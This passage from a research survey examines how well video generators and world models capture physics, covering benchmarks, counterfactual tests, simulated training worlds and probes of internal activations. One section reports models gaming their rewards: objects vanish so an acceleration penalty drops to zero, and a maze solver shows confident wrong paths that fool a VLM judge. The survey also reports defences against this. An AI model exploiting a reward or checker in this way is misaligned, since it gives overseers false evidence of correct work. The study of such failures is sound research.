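The best success rate, 36%, is low for such simple events, but a video could fail without breaking a physical law. Cosmos3-Super almost always passed the plausibility check and failed mainly because objects changed their appearance, which happened in about half of its fall and collision videos. Wan 2.2, by contrast, scored only 0.47 for plausibility on falls, although its backgrounds were the most stable and its motion was the closest to the references.

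Giving the models five frames instead of one raised the success rate of Cosmos3-Super from 19% to 30% and that of the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos 2.5 from 12% to 23%. The 14-billion-parameter Cosmos 2.5 succeeded less often, at 14% with five frames and 8% with one. Most of that drop came from unstable backgrounds. Plausibility hardly changed, and people rated the larger model's motion slightly higher, so the result is better evidence that size didn't improve the physics than that it made the physics worse.

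To measure the effect of each factor, Begiristain and colleagues compare the scores of videos that differ only in that factor. They calculate sensitivity by dividing the average difference in score by the average difference between videos made with different random seeds. A sensitivity above 1 means that changing the factor affects quality more than changing the seed does. New colours generally had the least effect, while a new viewpoint caused large differences in every model. MiniMax H3 was the most consistent model when the object or its appearance changed, but it was highly sensitive to the viewpoint and the scene.

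The viewpoint result suggests that the models' predictions depend more on the picture than on the three-dimensional scene behind it. The scoring tools may also contribute to the result, because software that reconstructs an object's shape could easily work better from some angles than from others, and the seed comparison doesn't correct for this.

The "counterfactual physical consistency" that Begiristain and colleagues measure is weaker than a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. It measures how much the videos vary in quality, and doesn't directly compare what happens in them. A generator in which every ball hovers in mid-air, whatever its colour, could score as perfectly consistent. This doesn't seem to have distorted the results, because the generators with the lowest success rates tended to be the most sensitive (rank correlation −0.87).

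The generator is also never shown how the original event ended, so it has no particular case to reason about. To test a true counterfactual, the tester would show it a complete clip of a ball rolling off a table and ask where the same ball would have landed if the table had been lower. A simpler improvement would be to change only the ball's colour in the five opening frames and check whether the ball still lands in the same place.

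### Changing one physical quantity

*MultiEcho* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) measures the change in the output itself. Zhu and Zhang simulated nine physical systems, including springs, bouncing balls and spreading heat, and varied 24 physical quantities one at a time. They gave 16-frame clips of these simulations to five released models, keeping the models' weights fixed. To measure a model's response to stiffness, for example, they subtracted its output for a reference clip from its output for a clip with a stiffer spring.

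They tested each response in two ways. From the outputs at a low, a middle and a high value of the quantity, they predicted the complete response at values in between. They also tried to work backwards from an output to the quantity. Both scores are R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. These are the medians over the 24 quantities:

| Output | Predicting the response | Recovering the quantity |
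|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 0.350 | 0.885 |
| C-JEPA | 0.363 | 0.455 |
| Cosmos3-Nano, no prompt | 0.431 | 0.776 |
| Cosmos3-Nano, scene prompt | 0.410 | 0.530 |
| True next frame | 0.469 | 0.972 |

V-JEPA 2-AC is the version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts the results of a robot's actions. Its output contains plenty of information about the quantity, but the response is irregular. When heat spreads slightly faster, the output shifts in one direction, and at the next step the direction of the shift turns by about 119 degrees. For LeWM, a smaller model that also predicts internal representations, the direction turns by only 16 degrees, so its response is much easier to predict.

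Cosmos3-Nano is the only one of these models that draws the next frame, so its output can be compared with the true frame. Its frames hold less information about the quantity than the true frames do, and they hold even less when the model is given a description of the scene. Zhu and Zhang also made the prompt steer the generator more strongly in that configuration, so either change could have caused the further loss.

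A model can respond predictably to a change in one cause and still get the effect wrong. In tests on springs, heat and bouncing, LeWM and C-JEPA predicted effects with errors about as large as the true effect, even when Zhu and Zhang made the changes to the cause very small. A model whose output didn't change at all would do about as badly. LeWM's output does change, and in a predictable way for heat, but the change matches the real effect poorly. Similarly, models can learn to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity.

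A model can score well on accuracy and still get the direction of a cause's effect wrong. Suppose the temperature at some point is 50.0 degrees, and would be 50.4 if heat spread slightly faster. A model that predicts 50.3 for the first case and 50.2 for the second is off by less than 1% both times, but it wrongly predicts that faster spreading cools the point.

One experiment comes closer to a counterfactual because a model has to infer a hidden property from a material's earlier motion to predict what happens next. Zhu and Zhang simulated soft materials that differed in how strongly they damp motion, then reset the positions and velocities so that only the damping still differed. C-JEPA and V-JEPA 2-AC both met the preset standard for responding to visible differences, although that standard was low (R² values of 0.125 and 0.031 were enough). Neither passed the test on the part of the future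 that depends on damping. That test used a fixed method to read the answer from the model's output, so it could have missed information stored in another form.

The timing of the measurement also matters. The frame where a ball touches the ground does not yet show how bouncy the ball is, and attempts to recover its bounciness from the true picture gave an R² of −0.089. One frame later, the R² was 0.966. A tester who compared only the frames at impact would conclude that bounciness has no effect.

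These results show how the models perform in situations unlike those they were trained on. LeWM learned from a simulated robot arm, so its errors about heat don't show what it could have learned from suitable footage.

### Outside the training range

More training footage doesn't always help a model learn the right rule. Suppose two models train on falls with gravity between 8 and 12 m/s², and a tester then asks about a fall on the Moon, where gravity is about 1.6 m/s². One model might apply whatever gravity value it receives. The other might do the same but treat any value below 8 as 8. The two agree on every training example, so even infinitely many more examples from that range couldn't show which is right.

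*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) states this limit in general terms: data from inside the training range can't determine the response outside it unless one assumes something about how the quantity enters the law. The limit in the lamp example was different, because there even data on every position of the switch didn't determine the counterfactual.

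They then show what a suitable assumption can do. Their models compute the change in a system's state z as

θ g(z) + h(z),

where θ is the quantity that the tester will change, such as gravity or electric charge, and the model learns g and h from data. If g and h are correct for the states that the system passes through, the prediction is correct for any new value of θ. Without the assumed form, the model would have to learn a separate response for each value.

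Wang, Priye and colleagues tested this on simulations of two systems of charged particles and of shallow water, using models with only about nine thousand parameters. The models responded correctly to values they had never seen, including a reversed sign and a different gravity. Models of the same size without the assumed structure did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. As expected from the theory, each structured model failed when the tester changed a quantity that doesn't enter by simple multiplication, such as the exponent in a power law. Errors were then between 7 and a billion times larger than within the training range. Models given the correct form for that quantity succeeded.

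Someone has to supply this structure, and it has to be correct. A model that assumes a force is proportional to speed will extrapolate badly if the force grows with the square of the speed. The result also means that an intervention tests extrapolation only if the new value lies outside the training range. The limits of that range are hard to determine for a generator trained on internet video. Almost all real footage comes from places with Earth's gravity, but slow-motion clips, cartoons and films set in space may teach a model something about how motion looks under different gravity.

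A weaker assumption can also help. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, added a module that forces a model's internal variables into a causal graph without loops but leaves the model to learn the law itself. In one test, the tester alters the state of one of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and the model must pick the right next state from a set of candidates. The module raised one model's score from 11% to 41%. Its training can also use the simulator's true states, so some of the gain may come from that information.

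### Asking what would have happened

Testers can also ask a model counterfactual questions in words. They show a VLM a video of an event and ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. The video supplies the particular case that CRONOS lacks, and the model doesn't have to draw the answer.

CausalVQA, a 2025 benchmark by Foss and colleagues, tests causal reasoning with videos of real situations. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), its five types of question require a model to describe what a video shows, anticipate what comes next, answer hypotheticals, answer counterfactuals, and plan how to reach a goal. The benchmark is designed to make answers hard to guess from a question's wording alone. The best models did significantly worse than people, particularly on anticipation and hypothetical questions.

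Such a question is fair only if the video provides enough information to answer it. One clip of the staircase lamp wouldn't show whether the lamp would have been on with the downstairs switch in the other position. General knowledge is usually enough to answer a question about a glass that slips off a table, but then a model may answer correctly without using the video.

Newer benchmarks therefore also examine how a model reaches its answer. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) introduces CausalPhys, which pairs each of more than 3,000 questions with an expert-drawn causal graph and checks the model's written reasoning against it. Current VLMs often give plausible but wrong answers, and training them to follow the causal structure improved both their answers and their reasoning. In *CaST-Bench* (2026), a model has to find the chain of events behind an outcome and show where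 and when each event appears in the video. Current models struggle with this too, but their answers become more accurate when they reason from a correct chain.

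## Training models on worlds whose laws are known

When a commercial video generator draws a correct bounce, it may have learned a rule about bounces, or its training footage may have included a very similar one. Outsiders can't check, because they don't have the footage. An experimenter can instead simulate a small world and train a model on it, leaving some cases out of the training data. A model that has learned the rule should get the missing cases right, while one that has only stored examples should make mistakes that resemble the nearest training examples.

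### Balls that turn into squares

In 2024, researchers trained diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional videos of coloured shapes. The videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways. The models had 22 to 310 million parameters and trained on up to three million videos. Each model received three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest. Software located the balls and compared their speeds with the simulator's.

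The models were nearly perfect inside the training range. For a ball at constant speed, the largest model's average error was 0.012 in the simulator's units, close to the software's own error of 0.010 on the true videos. With speeds or sizes outside the range, the error rose to 0.427, and neither more videos nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

Training data can't settle what happens outside their range, so a gap in the middle is a fairer test. The researchers trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then showed it balls at speeds in between. The generated balls tended to speed up or slow down until they resembled a training video. A model that had learned that a free ball keeps its speed should not do this. With a narrower gap, the model reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly.

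The researchers also identified which features the models used to match a new case to an old one. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape right after the given frames, turning blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Using similar tests of other features, the researchers ranked colour as most important, followed by size, velocity and shape. The order of size and velocity is the least certain because the models usually kept both.

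Models could also combine pieces of different examples. In busier scenes, each with four of eight possible objects, the researchers tested a model on ten combinations it had never seen. People judged 67% of its videos implausible when it had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The larger training set also had ten times as many videos, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone.

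### A street map that cannot exist

Sequences of symbols allow a stricter test than videos do, because the experimenter can list every legal move. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets.

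Both models did well on the usual measures of whether a model has learned a city's layout. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. But predicting legal moves can require very little knowledge. In a game where players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

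Two positions that allow the same next move may still differ several moves later, so Vafa and colleagues compared longer continuations. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its turns a probability of more than 1%. (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) offers an alternative that doesn't depend on such a threshold, to which results can be sensitive.) They ran two tests:

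- Compression: take two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows one after the first route but not after the second, the pair scores zero.
- Distinction: take routes to two different intersections, and find the shortest continuations that are legal from one but not from the other. The model should separate the intersections in the same way.

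They also tested detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn and let the model continue from there.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
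| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, detours at 50% of turns | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Vafa and colleagues wrote a program that drew the street map implied by the models' routes. It used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The map from the random-walk model had streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the team added random errors to true routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the model's map.

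A model with an impossible map can still handle detours. The random-walk model's map was impossible, but it still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced. The model that collapsed had trained only on shortest routes, so it had never seen a driver recover from a wrong turn. Similarly, in the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the testers forced other moves on it, while one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which what an agent must have learned depends on the range of changes it can handle.

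### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law of force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned that law. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999.

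They then tested what the model had learned by seeing how it generalised from a little new information. Under Newton's laws, a few numbers fix what a planet does next: the masses and the relative positions and velocities. These make up the state. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

1. Create 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 orbits with the values of some simple function of the state.
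2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. Have every copy predict values for orbits that it wasn't fine-tuned on.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions from copy after copy, as they do from a simple reference model that receives the true state.

The transformer did poorly. Its copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

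In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, then used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance r. When the software received predictions based on the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

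One objection is that the force on a planet can't be worked out from its orbit alone. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects the orbit. The reference model, by contrast, is given the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁e⁻ʳ). In another test, they rescaled the forces on each planet so that its mass cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor. The missing mass may therefore explain some of the strange formulas, but not the whole failure.

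The probe can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. For Othello, where two boards are either the same or different, it reduces to two probabilities:

- P(same prediction | same board), which should be high
- P(different prediction | different boards), which should also be high

A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An untrained one scored higher, at 0.71 and 0.84. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both to predict which player had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so the trained model had learned something useful about the board. The most likely explanation, which the team suggests, is that it groups boards by their legal next moves, which is all its original task required.

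In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question was whether models have made the leap from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transformer can at least come closer. It attributed part of the 2025 model's failure to how the model received positions. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins and each bin was treated as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, a circular orbit looked like a few blurred clouds in the model's internal representation, and a law about distance is hard to learn without a good representation of position.

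Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With 100 positions, a simple readout of the model's internal activations recovered the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse's size and orientation less well.

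The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt, the next position r is approximately

rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only two positions has little choice but to work out a. A model that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which averages out noise and also gives better predictions. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours Kepler over Newton here, and a better score on orbits would be evidence against the force law.

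This doesn't overturn the 2025 result. Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every system the same central mass. They also looked for the force inside the model, while Vafa's team tested whether the model would apply it to a new task, which a model could fail to do even if it contained the force.

### A lamp in an earthquake

All of these models were trained from scratch on one small world. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six large video generators that had already learned a great deal about what things look like. They trained each one on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generator receives a first frame and the motion of the ceiling, and generates a video of the lamp swinging. The training only compares this output with the correct video and doesn't use any explicit physical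 law.

A hanging lamp of equivalent length L, at angle θ, obeys

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ,

where ω² = g/L, ζ is a small amount of damping, and u is the position of the ceiling. Since sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, a model can get the largest term right and miss the rest. Li and colleagues therefore tested the physics one order at a time:

| Order | What should happen | Share of the swing's squared displacement | Models that passed |
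|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The lamp swings most when the ceiling moves at its natural frequency | nearly all | 6 of 6 |
| θ² | The lamp rises at both ends of its swing, because its rod is rigid | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| θ³ | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

The last effect is that a lamp released at 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer per swing than one released at 10 degrees. Few of the training videos contained swings wide enough to show this, but five models still reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a true swing. The test was lenient, since a model only had to be closer to the true behaviour than to the simpler approximation. The five models' typical results ranged from 60% to 132% of the correct lengthening, so they had learned the effect but not its exact size.

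The models could have copied the period from the two seconds they saw. To rule this out, Li and colleagues replaced those two seconds with a false swing that ended in the same position but had a period that didn't depend on its width. The effect shrank only slightly.

Six seconds into a clip, they also changed the cause directly by halving the ceiling's motion, replacing it with a different motion, or stopping it. The model based on Wan 2.2 followed 60 of 63 such changes accurately, while the one based on SANA-Video 2.0, the weakest of the six, followed 27.

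The sharpest contrast with the coloured balls came from lamps that were longer or shorter than any in training, which Wan made swing at close to the right rate. The lengths implied by their periods were typically within 6.3% of the true lengths, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. A model that only matched stored cases should have made each lamp swing like the nearest training example.

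Earlier training seems to have made the difference. Li and colleagues also trained two smaller models on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator. These had about half of Wan's error on familiar cases and also passed the test on wide swings. But when three lamps hung in the scene, both models merged them into a single lamp in the middle, where the lamp hung in every training video. All six pretrained models kept the lamps separate. The 2024 results on matching colours and shapes may therefore apply more to models trained from scratch on narrow footage than to video generators in general.

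When given a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees, only Wan made the lamp swing correctly, and only with three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo-1.5's lamp hung motionless every time, although it swung correctly when the model was first given two seconds of motion. Every training video had started with the lamp at rest, so the model had learned how a swinging lamp moves but not that a tilted lamp starts to swing. Someone who tested it only with single frames would have concluded that it had learned nothing about pendulums. The same problem could affect any benchmark that starts from one frame, including most of those that measure gravity.

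Brief events were harder than continuous ones. Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks from edge to edge and loses speed each time it hits the floor. The generated block lost only 31% as much speed as it should have, and this figure stayed below half even when the model was given true footage to continue from. The videos had a fixed side view and a black background, so the results show what these generators can learn from clean examples, not what they have learned from the internet.

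### Rewarding the constraint itself

Developers can also build the law into the training. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with NewtonRewards, in *What about gravity in video generation?* They first fine-tuned a generator, OpenSora, on 50,000 simulated videos of objects that fall, fly through the air, or slide up and down ramps, all with constant acceleration. They then trained it further with two penalties.

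The first uses software that estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If φₜ is the flow at frame t, constant acceleration means that the flow changes by the same amount every time, so the penalty is

‖φₜ₊₁ − 2φₜ + φₜ₋₁‖².

The second penalty is meant to represent mass. It is the distance between V-JEPA 2's representations of the generated and simulated videos. Mass isn't visible, so this distance instead measures whether the generated video still looks like the right object in the right scene.

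With both penalties, the error fell by 12.4% in position, 5.9% in velocity and 8.5% in acceleration. On faster throws, higher drops and steeper ramps than in training, the error in acceleration fell by 16.1%. These gains are modest, and the error on the unfamiliar cases was still well above the original model's error on familiar ones.

When Le and colleagues trained without the mass penalty, objects began to vanish. A vanished object has no flow, so its acceleration penalty is zero. This version had the lowest acceleration error of all, 2.53 compared with 3.04 for the full method, so a tester who looked only at acceleration would have chosen it. Still objects probably score better because the error is calculated from differences between positions in successive frames, which magnify any jitter in a moving object.

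The acceleration penalty also doesn't constrain the strength of gravity, so even a ball that hovers satisfies it. Only the comparison with simulated videos pushes the model towards the right value.

### When the test becomes the target

A constraint is good evidence about a model partly because nobody trained the model to satisfy it. Once it becomes a reward, the model may satisfy it in ways the tester never intended, and a high score no longer shows that the rest of the physics is right. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video generator to solve mazes, using a VLM's judgment of the results as the reward rather than a constraint. The generator learned to show confident movement along plausible but wrong paths. The developers preferred rewards that compare the path itself with the correct one.

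Measured constraints are harder to exploit than a VLM, but the vanishing objects show that models can still exploit them. One defence is to multiply the parts of a reward instead of adding them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), which trains language models to write programs that solve physics problems, multiplies its score for obeying the equations by a score for accuracy, so a program that obeys the equations but gives the wrong answer gets a low reward. NewtonRewards adds its penalties, so a large gain on one can outweigh a loss on the other.

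The other defence is to keep some tests out of training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that score robots' behaviour, notes that developers usually measure a checker's accuracy on behaviour that nobody has optimised against it, which overstates how well it will work as a reward. It proposes scoring the trained robot with a panel of other checkers. If the robot has only learned to exploit the first checker's flaws, it will pass that checker and fail the panel. Correcting those flaws helps only for a while, because the robot can learn to exploit new ones in the next round of training.

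People can also serve as the outside check. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) had three VLMs vote on the rewards during training and then compared VLM judgments with human ones. The VLMs and humans agreed on 100% of the original model's animations, 88.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 88.7% after training on the rewards. Agreement dropped before the rewards were introduced, so the drop isn't a sign that the model had learned to fool the judges. Bad animations may be easier to agree about, and in one example the original model didn't produce a playable video.

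By this standard, some of the evidence for NewtonRewards is much better than the rest. Le and colleagues show that their model has the smallest acceleration residuals, but they trained it on that quantity. The 14.8% improvement in the overlap between generated and true objects is more convincing because separate software measured it, although the mass penalty also pulled the videos towards the same simulations. V-JEPA 2's prediction error on impossible events would now be a poor test of this generator, because the generator was trained on V-JEPA 2's representations. Better tests would use relations that the rewards don't constrain, such as the height of a bounce or the two-ball drop. These tests would stay independent only as long as developers didn't use them to choose between versions of the model.

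## Looking for physical knowledge inside the model

A model that generates a wrong video may still have learned something about the event, as HunyuanVideo-1.5's motionless lamp showed. Researchers therefore also look for physical knowledge inside models. Some measure surprise, which is how much a model's prediction error grows when something impossible happens. Others train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers pass to one another.

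### What surprise and probes can show

Surprise comes from the model's own predictions, so the tester doesn't have to train anything on the benchmark. If surprise is consistently higher when objects vanish, that suggests the predictions depend on those objects. But surprise can also rise for unrelated reasons, as Xu and Cai found, and it varies with settings such as the number of earlier frames the model receives.

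To build a probe, the tester runs clips labelled possible or impossible through the model, records the activations a from one layer, and fits a formula such as w·a + b to be positive for possible clips and negative for impossible ones. If the formula works on new clips, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two kinds in a simple form, but the model may not use it. Similarly, a video of a falling ball contains enough information to calculate gravity, even though the camera didn't use that information to record it. To find out whether the model uses the information, the tester has to alter the activations and check whether the predictions change accordingly. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because it may be present in a form that the formula can't detect.

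### V-JEPA on IntPhys and IntPhys 2

Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA's error was higher for the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs, where guessing would get 50%. V-JEPA was right 66% of the time on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two similar benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two VLMs did barely better than networks with random weights.

Those untrained networks are a baseline for how well a model can score without any knowledge of physics. They scored 58% on GRASP's test of whether objects need support. A smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on that test but didn't clearly beat the untrained networks on solidity or collisions. These scores are best cases, because the team chose the number of earlier frames that worked best for each model on each property.

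*IntPhys 2* is much harder. Each scene has four clips, arranged so that a model can't succeed by preferring one kind of motion. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path that may have a brick across it. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, while a sudden change of course is possible only with it. These are some of the 2025 results, in percent:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
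|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos 4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Model scores from 2026 are still far below those of people. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 scored between 52.8% and 54.0%, depending on how many earlier frames it received. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) used seven video models and trained probes on the benchmark itself. The probes scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

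### Where the information appears in V-JEPA 2

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder. On IntPhys, probes on the first third of the layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy then rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, and fell again towards the output. In simulated clips of a rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction only from about a third of the way through.

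A physics engine stores an object's direction once and uses it for every calculation. If V-JEPA 2 worked like that, it should use the same activations to represent direction and to separate possible from impossible clips. Joseph and colleagues found that only 7% to 13% of the part of the activations that separates these clips overlapped with the part that holds direction, about as much as for parts chosen at random.

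Attention heads are the parts of the network that combine information from different places and moments. When the team stopped the heads around the one-third mark from combining moments close together in time, the IntPhys probe's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. The encoder therefore needs this short-range processing to tell possible clips from impossible ones.

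Shifting the activations along one of the probe's dimensions left the ball's decoded direction more than 80 degrees from the target, while shifting them along all the relevant dimensions, of which there were dozens, brought it within half a degree. So an experimenter who alters one dimension and sees no effect can't conclude that the model ignores direction. These experiments measured only what a probe could read from the encoder afterwards. V-JEPA 2 makes its predictions with a separate network, which may not use the same information.

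### Reading plausibility from video generators

V-JEPA's lead over VideoMAEv2 suggested that models learn more physics by predicting representations than by predicting pixels. Esmati and colleagues' main result is evidence against this. They probed three diffusion-based video generators and found that physical plausibility was easier to read from them than from V-JEPA 2.

A diffusion model turns noise into video, so it has no ready-made activations for an existing clip. Esmati and colleagues obtained them by running the process backwards. If v(Z, t) is the direction in which the network would move a partly noisy video Z at time t, each backward step is

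Zₖ = Zₖ₊₁ − Δt · v(Zₖ₊₁, tₖ₊₁).

After 100 such steps, the clip has become noise, and the network has processed every version in between. The team took the activations from the halfway point, averaged each block's activations over the whole clip, and trained a linear probe on 60% of the data. (A block is one of the repeated units that make up the network.)

Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probes were right 81.27% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and 71.36% for the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2. The other two generators, CogVideoX and LTX, also beat both tested sizes of V-JEPA 2. These results are consistent with V-JEPA's 98%, which came from comparing two matched clips. The probes here had to judge each clip on its own, which is harder.

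The ten-point gap may be due more to averaging than to a difference in physical knowledge. Each score is an average over all of a network's blocks, and Joseph and colleagues found that the first third of V-JEPA 2 is close to useless for this task. An encoder that scored 50% in its first third and 82% in the rest would average 71%. Wan's best block reached 88.9%, within the range Joseph and colleagues report for V-JEPA 2's best layers on IntPhys. The study is good evidence that video generators contain this information, but weaker evidence that they contain more of it than V-JEPA 2 does.

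Esmati and colleagues also concluded that the generators construct the information themselves, since a probe on the compressed video that goes into the network scored only 50%. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) showed that this doesn't follow. The probe averaged each clip over time, which discards the order of the frames, and an object that vanishes is mainly a change over time. Ghorbani divided Wan's compressed video into a 4 × 4 grid and calculated the size of each cell's change from one frame to the next. A linear readout of those sizes picked out the physically possible clip in 78% of IntPhys pairs.

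The information was therefore already in the input. It had to be, since a network can learn about a clip only from the clip and the prompt. The generator makes this information easier to extract. Ghorbani's best readout of the input was right about 62% of the time on single clips, well below what Esmati and colleagues got from Wan's activations.

### Do generators know more than they show?

Esmati and colleagues claim in their subtitle that video diffusion models sometimes "know more than they show". But they ran their probes on benchmark clips that they supplied to the models, and recognizing that a supplied clip is physically impossible is a different task from generating a possible one. To show that a model has knowledge missing from its output, a tester has to compare the model's activations with the unfinished video it is producing at the same moment.

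Ghorbani made this comparison for models that generate human movement from text, where the physics of the unfinished result is easy to calculate. A fifth of the way through generation, a linear probe on the activations of one such model, MDM, predicted how well balanced the body would be in the final motion with an R² of 0.84. Calculating balance directly from the unfinished motion gave an R² of only 0.78, so the activations seem to contain information that the direct calculation misses.

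The advantage disappeared when Ghorbani gave the unfinished motion and the activations equally flexible readouts and tuned them with equal care. The unfinished motion then scored 0.89 and the activations 0.86, and combining the two brought no improvement. To check that the method could have detected an improvement, Ghorbani added a small artificial signal to the activations, and the same procedure found it.

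The one exception came early in the process, when the activations contained information beyond the unfinished motion about how fast a jumping body would fall. This raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43. Most of this advantage had gone by 60% of the way through, because the unfinished motion had become nearly as informative. Video generators may behave differently, and Ghorbani proposes testing them in the same way.

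To test how much different parts of a generator matter to its output, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block at a time while Wan generated a video, then used their probes to judge how plausible the result was. Noise in blocks 3 to 5 reduced plausibility the most, although plausibility was easiest to read from block 22. The most readable block therefore isn't necessarily the most important one. But the test doesn't establish that the physics is in the early blocks, because noise there also disturbs every block that follows.

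### A ball in a hidden region

Xie and Alanwar studied the step from V-JEPA 2's encoder to its predictor, which Joseph and colleagues had left out. They rendered simple scenes in which a ball moves along a row. Partway through, they hid the strip ahead of the ball and had the predictor fill it in. They then ran two complete versions of the scene through the encoder, one in which the ball keeps going and one in which it vanishes. These versions differ only inside the hidden strip.

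Let z₁ be the encoder's representation of the strip with the ball, z₀ its representation without the ball, and ẑ the prediction. The score is

e = (|ẑ − z₀| − |ẑ − z₁|) / |z₁ − z₀|,

which is positive if the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The test counts those scenes as "present".

For the version of V-JEPA 2 called ViT-H, the prediction counted as "present" in 92% of scenes in the first step after the ball was hidden, and in 0% by the next step, 0.27 seconds later. Two other sizes, ViT-L and ViT-g, also lost track of the ball within 0.3 seconds. Results were better when the ball had stopped before it was hidden, but ViT-H's prediction still counted as "present" in only 41% of scenes on average from half a second on. Copying the last visible view would have scored 97%.

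The drop from 0.92 to 0.00 makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The average e fell only from +0.014 to −0.030, still above the −0.094 average for scenes where nobody had drawn a ball. The prediction therefore kept a trace of the ball, but one too weak to keep the result above 0.00.

The result also depends on how much of the picture is hidden. V-JEPA 2 is trained to fill in about 90% of it. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much, ViT-H kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it almost at once. One possible explanation is that, when most of the picture is visible, the predictor fills the gap from its surroundings and makes little use of earlier frames.

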